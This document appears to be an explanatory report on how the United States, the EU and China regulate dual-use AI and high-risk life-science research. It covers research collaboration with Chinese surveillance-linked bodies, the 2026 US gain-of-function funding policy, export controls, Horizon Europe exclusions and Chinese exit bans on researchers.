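European researchers collaborate widely with Chinese ones too. In *AI Entanglements*, written for MERICS, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) found 36,951 AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at a Chinese institution and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. The great majority may have nothing to do with surveillance. To find risky examples, the team searched for terms such as "emotion recognition" and for Chinese partners that were police bodies or had close ties to them.

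A paper on detecting negative mental states from a person's pulse signal had authors from the University of Lincoln in England and China's Ministry of Public Security. Another, on stopping people from fooling face-recognition systems, had authors from the University of Oulu in Finland and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese institutions also took part in 49 EU-funded projects related to AI, including one on identifying people from images. The Chinese government has funded Chinese partners in such projects since 2015. These examples show that collaborations between European and Chinese institutions exist, but not how common they are.

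*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a more accusatory report published in December 2025 by the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks, examines two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research and summarized the main findings in a press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). The two laboratories had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, including researchers at MIT, Stanford and Oxford. The Shanghai institute's director came from CETC, the state company that built the police platform used for mass detention in Xinjiang.

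Western governments helped fund some of the work. The Shanghai institute's papers acknowledged the NSF 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the US Office of Naval Research once. The Human Rights Foundation also describes research with Carnegie Mellon University, supported by the NSF and the Office of Naval Research, on tracking many people through a crowd. In a separate statement, the foundation also names Horizon Europe as a funder.

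The link between CETC and the Shanghai institute is a serious reason for caution, but the report's totals need careful reading. The 3,000 papers cover every subject the laboratories work on, including medical imaging. An acknowledgement of American funding usually records a grant to one author, so it doesn't show that the money went to Shanghai. Strategy Risks itself says the Chinese laboratories rarely appear as direct recipients, and argues that this lets them avoid a funder's checks.

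Some of the examples are also weaker than they sound. Neuroscientists developed AlphaTracker, a program from a collaboration with MIT and Johns Hopkins University, to follow laboratory mice. The press release presents it as capable of continuously monitoring individuals in a crowd. Similar methods can track people, but by that standard much ordinary computer vision would be suspect.

Strategy Risks also looked at about 30 AI ethics centres and found that only two had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. This count covers only public statements, and a centre that stayed silent could still have advised its university against a particular partner.

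NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that the universities did not reply to questions from its sister outlet, The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. It is therefore hard to know whether anyone at MIT or Oxford assessed the partnerships beforehand. An IRB would have had no particular reason to do so, since a co-author's other clients are outside its remit.

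New cases keep appearing. Kredo (2026), in *University of Wisconsin Researchers ‘Helped China Tighten Its Surveillance Machine’*, reports on an investigation which concluded that nearly a decade of the researchers' work with Chinese partners had "likely" helped build China's surveillance system. The article appeared in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, and "likely" leaves open whether any particular result reached the police.

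In September 2026 the British government told universities to stop working with a Chinese institute that MI5, its domestic security service, calls a front for spying, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). China denies the accusation. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on the institute's projects. The British decision was a security control rather than an ethical judgment on the research.

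## How is dual-use AI research controlled?

Governments have written their most detailed rules on dual-use research for biology, where experiments intended to prevent epidemics could conceivably cause one. These rules now affect AI because scientists use it to design proteins and other biological parts. Outside biology, export law and research grant conditions are the main controls on dual-use AI research. Much military work has its own rules.

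### The American policy of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces a 2024 policy that relied on a list of dangerous agents. According to NIH, that list included all microbes in the highest official risk group and most in the group below.

The 2024 policy took effect in May 2025, in the same week as an executive order on biological research that led NIH to drop it, according to the agency's *Implementation Update*. Gillum and Vogel discussed the policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers at a two-day workshop, where participants complained of ambiguous wording and a lack of usable federal guidance.

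The new policy has no list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move towards judging research by its potential consequences. The policy bars federal money for most work in two categories.

Dangerous gain-of-function research makes a biological agent, such as a virus or a toxin, more harmful. The definition lists seven outcomes, among them spreading more easily, resisting treatment and bringing back an extinct agent. Research falls under the ban if it could seriously harm society and either is meant to achieve one of these outcomes, does achieve one or has a substantial risk of doing so.

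International research of concern includes any life-science research in a "country of concern", and research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern, even if the subject is harmless. Research that could pose a threat in other countries with inadequate oversight can still receive American funding, but only after the funding agency has assessed the risk.

One of the two bans is meant to protect the public from an outbreak, while the ban on entities of concern is a security control. The gain-of-function rules also require reviewers to consider harm to public health, farming and the economy. A virologist may therefore have to address downstream harm that the chatbot laboratory's institutional review board (IRB) would never discuss.

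### The path of a borderline proposal

A microbiologist might seek a federal grant to study how a virus responds to a new drug. If the work could plausibly make the virus resistant to treatment, the policy treats it as "potential" gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it only after a review confirms that it falls outside the ban.

The microbiologist must judge the project herself and put her conclusion in writing. Before she applies, she and a committee at her university write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members who know enough biology to review the work. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.

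If the agency is interested, the microbiologist and the committee add a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to prevent the dangerous result. The agency sends these to a single government-wide review body. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for some emergencies and national security projects. The agency then decides whether to fund the research.

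The university committee checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the microbiologist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, she can lose her current federal funding and her eligibility for life-science grants for up to five years. The government may hold her university responsible as well. Each year, the review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless.

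The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It is independent of the applicant but not of the state, much like China's expert re-examination panels. But the American body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

Even scientists who favour strict oversight have doubts about the wording. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 科技导报, cites the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of such experiments. He thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond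 to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The strongest evidence for these worries comes from the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025. According to the Chinese article, about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Jay Bhattacharya, the head of NIH, defends the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue, but few people would say that of most tuberculosis research.

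### One protein project, with and without a Chinese partner

The policy is more lenient towards in silico research, which is done entirely by computation. It doesn't prohibit such work, even when the software designs new biological agents, "unless it involves an entity of concern". The gain-of-function rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent in a laboratory based on a computer design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI itself.

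For example, an American university could train a model to design enzymes that break down plastic waste, either alone or with a laboratory in Shanghai. The table assumes that the US government counts China as a country of concern, which is very likely.

| What the project does | American team alone | With the laboratory in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Designs harmless enzymes on a computer | Federal money allowed | No federal money |
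| Also makes the harmless enzymes | Federal money allowed | No federal money |
| Also does laboratory work that might make a pathogen more dangerous | Federal money only after review | No federal money |

A partner in Shanghai triggers the ban, even though their help doesn't make the enzymes more dangerous. The ban covers all life-science research in a country of concern, and the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research. The ban would apply even if the partner were unpaid, because agencies must check everyone who contributes substantially to a project. A Chinese scientist employed at the American university would not trigger this ban, because for individuals it applies only to research outside the United States.

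A reasonable argument for the distinction is that an American agency can stop a grant and demand records from an American university, but has no such power over a laboratory in Shanghai that makes something the model has designed. The argument is weaker for work that the team will publish anyway. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal office for health emergencies, states that the policy is not intended to impede publication. The Shanghai scientists could therefore read the paper and perhaps download the model, though they would lack the experience of building it and any details that the Americans left out.

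The exemption for computation also makes sense, because a digital design can't infect anyone and a ban would stop much useful medical research. But someone has to catch a dangerous design before it is physically produced.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA are well placed to act as a control on dual-use AI research. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers. Benchtop machines that make DNA must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that privately funded laboratories can still buy from other suppliers.

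The July policy has a similar gap. Universities that receive federal life-science money must report potential gain-of-function research that someone else funds, but an AI company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. A company that ignores this advice may find it harder to get federal money later. According to the policy, a full ban would need new legislation.

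### A list that hasn't appeared

The policy doesn't name the countries of concern, but the 2025 executive order behind it gave China and Iran as examples. A separate 2025 NIH rule on sharing human tissue samples names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Cancer Letter's *NIH announces restrictions on human biospecimen sharing with China* (2025). Agencies may use the same six countries, but they don't have to.

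Officials had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to list entities of concern and issue guidance to universities, though another part of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running log of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance. Neither the guidance nor the list appeared to be public by early December. The government has to publish the list only "as appropriate", so parts of it may remain secret.

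Because of the delay, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged gain-of-function projects on hold until the agency has its own requirements. The delay also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether to avoid an institution, such as a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore, when its host country is not of concern.

The ban could extend beyond biology. In June, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed an amendment that would forbid anyone to use a federal research award in any field to collaborate with entities on the government's restricted lists. A computer vision project would then face much the same limit as an enzyme project.

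### Dangerous biology in China

China regulates dangerous biology largely through laws that bind everyone, including companies that take no public money. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, forbids biotechnology research that endangers public health and classifies other projects by risk. Only organisations established in China may carry out high- and medium-risk projects, and they must obtain approval or register the work. For forbidden research, the authorities can fine offenders up to 10 million yuan, or more if they made large profits, and ban the people responsible from the field for life.

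China has separate rules for laboratories. In *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, Zhang (2026) traces their growth to the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 and related laboratory infections. Regulations from 2004 sort microbes into four risk groups and treat the two highest-risk groups as highly pathogenic. Laboratories need official approval for experiments with highly pathogenic microbes that infect humans.

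China's criminal law makes some offences punishable by prison. It has covered spreading infectious microbes since 1997, and amendments in force since 2021 added crimes such as illegally sending human genetic material abroad. A researcher who only skips an ethics review would not normally commit any of these crimes. The United States also has criminal laws on biological weapons and on possessing certain dangerous agents, so the two countries differ less than a comparison of Chinese criminal law with American funding policy suggests.

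Ethics guidelines add some detail. China's 2003 principles on embryonic stem cells support research for therapy but oppose it for reproduction. The science ministry issued guidelines on human genome editing in 2024. Chinese scientists also helped write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, a voluntary code under which researchers should consider how others could misuse their work.

The list of high-risk research attached to the 2023 Measures contains four biological and medical activities, all of which need expert re-examination:

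- creating new species that could greatly affect human health, values or the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and letting the animals develop in the womb;
- changing the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos in basic research;
- testing invasive brain-computer interfaces on patients.

This list does not include designing an enzyme on a computer, so the plastic-eating enzyme project would probably not need review by an expert panel in China. The university might still require an ordinary ethics review if it saw a risk to health or the environment. Chinese law has no clear equivalent of the American exemption for computation. Zhang finds that the Chinese system still falls short on the risks of merging technologies and on the boundaries of regulation, the two weaknesses most likely to matter for AI in biology.

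China also restricted foreign partners in biology early. It introduced rules on human genetic resources in 1998, after disputes over American projects that collected Chinese genes in the 1990s. The current regulations, from 2019, bar foreign organisations from collecting such material in China themselves and require them to work with a Chinese partner. An American team that wanted to train a medical model on Chinese patients' genetic data could therefore face restrictions in both countries.

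### Export licences and civilian grants in the EU

The EU has no general counterpart to the American ban on funding gain-of-function research. Its directives set safety standards for laboratories that handle dangerous or genetically modified microbes, and national authorities enforce those standards. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening duties on sellers of synthetic DNA.

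Export control is more uniform. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 lists goods, software and technology that need a licence from a member state before they leave the EU. Sending a file abroad, or giving someone there access to it, counts as an export. The list includes certain pathogens and powerful computers but has no general entry for AI models.

Exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted product if the authorities tell them it could help build weapons of mass destruction, or serve a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo. A similar rule covers surveillance technology that a government could use for repression. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on this rule discuss face and emotion recognition. A licensing office may therefore have to consider how a foreign police force would use a program, even if no ethics committee considered this during its development.

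The EU also separates civilian from military research through its grants. Horizon Europe's rules require most of the programme to focus exclusively on civil applications. A team can use a grant to develop a drone for inspecting bridges, even if an army might later find it useful, but not to develop a military drone. The European Defence Fund, a separate programme of more than 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, funds that work.

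The Commission wants to relax this division. In a January 2024 white paper, it suggested several ways to support dual-use research, and in April 2025 it proposed opening a Horizon Europe scheme for young companies to defence technology. Its July 2025 proposal for the next programme, planned for 2028 to 2034, would allow dual-use research much more widely. The Commission argues that Europe pays twice when civilian and military researchers develop similar technology separately.

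There are also good arguments against the change. Military partners may insist on secrecy, which makes it harder for other scientists to check the results. Researchers who joined a civilian project may not want to help build a weapon. Many German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research, but in 2024 the state of Bavaria banned such clauses at its universities. The ban is an unusually clear case of a Western government stopping universities from imposing an ethical restriction on themselves.

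### What Chinese military contracts show

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove much of the boundary between civilian and military research that Horizon Europe still draws. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, traces the idea back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods too. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence plans. It is meant to let the army draw on civilian technology and to have civilian firms compete for military contracts. Chinese officials now use the term less in public, but their goals seem to be the same.

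To find out who supplies the army with AI, the researchers collected 2,857 public notices of contracts it had awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to pick out the notices about AI or autonomous systems, then checked some of the results by hand. The purchases included self-driving vehicles, image recognition, logistics software and virtual reality.

Of the 3,789 organisations that bid for these contracts, 1,560 won at least one. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more. State-owned companies and institutes with long-standing military ties remain the largest suppliers, making up eleven of the top fifteen. CETC, the company behind the police platform in Xinjiang, was among the state-owned companies that won the most contracts.

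But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Some universities without well-documented military links also won contracts for products with clear military uses.

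Civilian organisations supply the Chinese army with AI, but McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether military-civil fusion is the reason. Companies also have commercial reasons to bid for contracts. A small public contract can lead to larger ones without open competition, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies and other advantages.

The amounts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The data exclude classified contracts, so the army's real spending on AI is almost certainly higher. The researchers warn that their sample may not be representative. They also relied on companies' own disclosures to classify their ownership, so some "nontraditional" vendors probably have hidden ties to the state.

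The number of contracts grew about 20 percent, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study's figure is 16 percent.

These findings make it harder for a foreign university to choose a partner. The vast majority of the companies and institutions outside the state-owned group were not under American sanctions, so checking the sanctions lists would not have revealed their military work. But one contract for warehouse software doesn't mean that a whole university does military research. McFaul and colleagues recommend more precise controls that would let harmless collaborations continue.

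China is not alone in wanting civilian firms to work for the military. The study borrows the term "nontraditional vendor" from an American advisory board that wanted the Pentagon to buy more from such companies. American firms can publicly refuse this work. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract for analysing drone video. Comparable public refusals by Chinese companies are hard to find.

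### Military AI outside the general rules

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations release or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a company, a university or an army does the work. The Act therefore doesn't apply to a persuasive chatbot that a European defence ministry commissions solely to influence enemy soldiers. It does apply if the ministry later gives the chatbot to a health agency for a vaccination campaign. If a system is built for both military and civilian purposes, the Act covers it from its release.

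Member states insisted on this exclusion because the EU treaties leave national security to them. The EU can still attach conditions to its own funding. The European Defence Fund cannot fund the development of lethal autonomous weapons that leave no meaningful human control over whom they attack, although it can support defences against them. The AI Act does not ban a member state from developing such a weapon with its own money.

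The United States has no general AI law, and the Pentagon writes its own rules for military AI. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before formal development begins and again before soldiers use them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in an urgent military situation, and the department can rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

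China told other governments in a 2021 position paper that weapons should remain under human control. The paper deals with diplomacy, not the approval of experiments, and China's ethics measures do not make clear who would review an army laboratory's work.

In all three systems, the armed forces largely supervise their own AI research. The American rules are the easiest for outsiders to examine because the Pentagon publishes its directive, but the reviewers are still not independent.

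### When publishing counts as an export

American and EU dual-use export laws both allow researchers to publish some work without a licence, because requiring one for every paper that a foreigner might read would stop a great deal of ordinary science.

American export rules don't apply to most published information, or to technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily share widely. A university loses this protection if it accepts limits on publication for commercial or security reasons, such as a military sponsor's right to veto a paper. The protection doesn't cover equipment, so a scientist may be free to publish a method but need a licence to ship the computer that runs it.

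A 1985 presidential directive sets out the principle behind these rules. If the government needs to keep federally funded research secret for national security, it should normally classify that research instead of restricting unclassified work. Researchers therefore usually know from the start whether their project is classified.

AI models are harder to control because publishing one gives others a working product as well as a description. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most advanced models. It exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Under either approach, an American laboratory needs no licence to release its chatbot openly.

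The EU exempts basic scientific research and technology already in the public domain from its dual-use controls. It defines basic research more narrowly than many scientists do, as work that aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than at a specific practical goal. Work to make a model faster could fall outside this definition, though researchers will seldom need the exemption if the technology is not on the control list.

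A dispute in the Netherlands showed how awkward the definition can be. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier and his team in Rotterdam found that a bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending the full study to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in 2012. In 2013 a court sided with the government, partly because it thought the research had a practical aim. An appeal court threw out that judgment on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

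Chinese law is less explicit. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data about controlled items and applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives such data to a foreigner, even inside China. The law contains no general exemption for published research, but the commerce ministry has written exemptions into some individual controls. For example, an October 2025 notice on rare-earth technology exempted technology in the public domain and basic scientific research.

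A separate Chinese catalogue restricts the export of particular technologies. Since 2020 it has included some speech technology, software that interprets what users want, and systems that recommend content based on personal data. The laboratory with the persuasive chatbot might need a licence to transfer parts of its system to a foreign partner. The catalogue has not stopped DeepSeek and other Chinese companies from publishing the weights of powerful language models for anyone to download. A university unsure whether it needs a licence would have to ask its provincial commerce department.

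## What happens when governments restrict researchers and their partners?

Chinese scientists, including AI researchers, can now be barred from leaving the country if they share controlled technology abroad without a licence. This rule is in Article 4 of a new regulation on exit and entry. The State Council published the regulation on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026) counts 19 articles in the regulation. Most have little to do with science and cover matters such as false visa applications, immigration agents and the safety of tourists.

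### Three grounds for an exit ban

Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* lets the authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country in three situations, according to Sinocism's translation (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
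| Unlawful activities abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | No limit given |

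Officials can also refuse to let someone leave for lying about the purpose of a trip.

For AI researchers, the technology ground matters most. Song and Guan, lawyers who have analysed the regulation for companies, stress that it requires an actual violation, so officials can't ban people just because of their job or employer. But a violation can be easy to commit. The lawyers advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could transfer controlled technology. A member of the chatbot laboratory might break the rules by explaining a restricted part of the system to a colleague in Zurich.

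The authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis, and of how to challenge it. It can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Because the technology ground for a ban concerns security, the exception could apply to many of the researchers who most need the notice, and some might learn of a ban only at the border.

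The article on notice mentions "avenues of redress" but doesn't create a new one. Under general Chinese administrative law, people can ask for a decision to be reconsidered or sue, and a request to reconsider a ministry's decision goes back to the same ministry. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) lists protecting travellers' lawful rights among the regulation's aims. The written notice serves that aim only for people who receive it.

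The government gives fairly ordinary reasons for the rules. Its official question-and-answer text, reproduced by Zhitongcaijing (2026), mentions people who leave under false pretences for illegal gambling or telephone fraud, and others who illegally transfer technology once abroad. Critics worry more about how far officials could stretch the wording. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, points out that embassies and provincial governments would judge what a person had done overseas. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China uses this "wide remit" only from actual cases. No ban on an AI researcher under Article 4 appears to be public so far.

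### Prior approval for AI staff

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, has reported much broader restrictions. According to its May 2026 article, which appears in ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official approval before they travel abroad. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies. According to the sources, officials now also select people in private firms based on their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their trips.

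In September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now also covered some families. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of that story, says the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives need permission even for short trips. The rule isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of all restricted staff. The sources expected the list of people to grow.

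The reported practice began before the regulation took effect and doesn't match it. Article 4 applies to people who have broken a rule, while Bloomberg's sources describe people who need permission without being accused of anything. Article 4 also doesn't mention relatives. Song and Guan find no new general system of exit approval in the regulation, and they distinguish an employer's internal approval from a formal ban that border officers enforce. The reported approvals could go through employers, but Bloomberg doesn't explain how they work.

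China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May. The sources said the curbs weren't necessarily connected with Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and that Meta bought for $2 billion before Beijing demanded that the deal be undone. Authorities had reportedly barred two Manus founders from leaving China during an investigation. Investment rules in force since 1 July also restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. These rules make the reports plausible, but the reports don't show how many researchers need permission or how often officials refuse it.

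### Horizon Europe closes most projects to China

The EU restricts research partners rather than its own researchers' travel. In 2023 it excluded Chinese organisations from Horizon Europe's innovation projects, whose results are close to market. The programme for 2026 and 2027 extends the exclusion to most projects that develop new knowledge or test whether a technology is feasible (Science|Business, *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year*, 2026).

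| Type of project | Can Chinese organisations take part? |
|---|---|
| Innovation projects | No, unless a call makes an exception |
| Research on health, digital technology or civil security | No, unless a call makes an exception |
| Research on culture and society, climate and energy, or food and natural resources | In some groups of calls |

Most AI research is closed because it falls under digital technology. Some of the EU's "missions", its programme for countries with weaker research systems, and its New European Bauhaus scheme remain open, according to UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy*. A company in Europe controlled by a Chinese owner can also be ineligible for innovation projects on critical technologies if the call excludes such companies.

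A harsher clause in the draft programme excluded the Seven Sons of National Defence from every kind of project, including those open to other Chinese institutions, according to CEIAS's *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025), an analysis from a Slovak research institute. The Seven Sons are seven universities that do a lot of military research, including Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. China's industry ministry runs them and also leads the supervision of AI ethics in China. UKRO's summary of the adopted rules doesn't mention the clause, so applicants would need to check the current text.

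The Commission says it wants to protect European intellectual property from "undesired" transfers, which it believes Chinese state policy encourages. Chinese partners have often paid their own costs, so the exclusion mainly protects knowledge rather than EU money. CEIAS also mentions China's growing scientific strength and several embarrassing cases. RWTH Aachen University in Germany had worked with some of the Seven Sons, and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands faced scrutiny over joint dual-use research with military-linked institutions.

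In April 2024 German police arrested three people on suspicion of passing military technology to China. According to prosecutors, the suspects had used their company to commission a study of ship engine parts from a German university. The Horizon rules apply only to projects in the EU programme, so they would not have prevented that contract.

Chinese critics see the exclusion as an admission of weakness. In Caixin's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026), Zhang Mengting of Ningbo University argues that Europe is good at basic research but poor at turning it into products, and that it is cutting itself off from a country that leads in AI patents. Zhang also warns that exclusion can backfire, since China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, after losing its role in the EU's Galileo project. But China had launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000, before it joined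 Galileo, which weakens the example.

The commentary also cites Joy Zhang, a sociologist who accepts the EU's worry about intellectual property but thinks theft is a bigger problem in companies than in basic research. If she is right, restricting basic research while leaving private contracts alone targets the smaller problem. CEIAS fears that heavy restrictions would slow European science, and it favors checking partners individually and excluding only some. Universities would then need to know what their partners do, which is hard when civilian institutions that are on no sanctions list win military contracts.

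### American visas and disclosure forms

In the United States, federal money can't support life-science work with entities of concern. In other fields, the rules more often require researchers to declare their foreign ties, and the government then decides how to respond.

A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have worked or studied at, or received money from, an institution that supports military-civil fusion. It doesn't apply to undergraduates. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could stop 3,000 to 5,000 students a year from starting American graduate courses. Officials don't publish a full list of the institutions, so applicants may not know that their old university is covered until a consulate refuses them a visa.

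The US government has been inconsistent about how many Chinese students it wants. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them.

Disclosure rules apply to American researchers too. Under a January 2021 presidential memorandum and later laws, senior members of a team seeking federal funding must list their appointments and research support, including foreign money and in-kind help, such as staff paid by a foreign university. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also requires them to certify that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Such programs, typically run from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, offer pay or other benefits in return for acts such as transferring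 intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The definition doesn't cover ordinary conference talks or open joint research.

Universities also have to tell the Department of Education about foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year, and those with NSF funding have to report amounts above $50,000 from the four countries. In 2023 Stanford University paid $1.9 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had failed to disclose foreign support in grant applications.

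The Pentagon checks applicants' ties against a list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk, and the NSF has begun to assess proposals for security risks, starting with quantum technology. Since 2011 Congress has generally barred NASA from bilateral projects with China unless the agency, after consulting the FBI, certifies that the projects pose no security risk. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

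None of these rules is about whether research treats people well, though one from the Justice Department comes closest. Since April 2025 it has barred Americans from selling or licensing large collections of sensitive personal data to Chinese buyers. For biometric data, such as fingerprints and faces, the ban applies to collections covering more than 1,000 people in a year. The rule is meant to keep data from a rival government, but it also protects people who never agreed to have their face data sold. It exempts work under a federal grant.

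### Are American and Chinese researchers working together less?

According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. It rose only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth in the period, but researchers from the two countries still wrote far more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries.

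In a more recent count, WIRED magazine found that 134 of the 4,497 papers at the 2024 NeurIPS conference had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3 to 2.7 percent, which doesn't look like a collapse in collaboration, though one leading conference can't represent the whole field. The count also predates the European and Chinese measures of 2026, whose effects will take a year or more to reach the journals.

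Student enrolment is a better early sign, since many collaborations begin between a doctoral student and a supervisor. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared the careers of ethnically Chinese graduate students with those of others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and more of them went to other English-speaking countries. Chinese scientists also cited American work less, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. Total Chinese enrolment in American universities fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, though the pandemic accounts for part of that fall.

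Fear of investigation may also lead researchers to drop legal joint papers. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated scientists for hiding ties to China, and several prosecutions of academics failed. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers, though worried scientists were perhaps more likely to answer.

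Chinese travel approvals could have a similar effect. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a Singapore-based researcher who expects elite scientists to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says, meaning the know-how people pick up by working together. Bloomberg adds that ambitious Chinese engineers may go abroad early, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

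### What a second ethics review adds

Article 12 of China's 2023 Measures requires a joint project to pass whatever ethics review the foreign partner's country prescribes. Fewer joint projects therefore mean fewer projects reviewed in two countries. How much protection is lost depends on what the second country would have required.

If the Swedish laboratory ran the chatbot experiment with a Chinese university, and each team recruited volunteers in its own country, a Chinese ethics committee and probably an expert panel would review the project. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority would review only the part in Sweden, because Swedish law doesn't extend to experiments elsewhere. If the project had Horizon Europe funding, the Commission's ethics experts could examine all of it, and the applicants would have to confirm that any work outside the EU would be legal in at least one member state.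 This condition is meant to prevent "ethics dumping", in which researchers move an experiment to a country with weaker rules.

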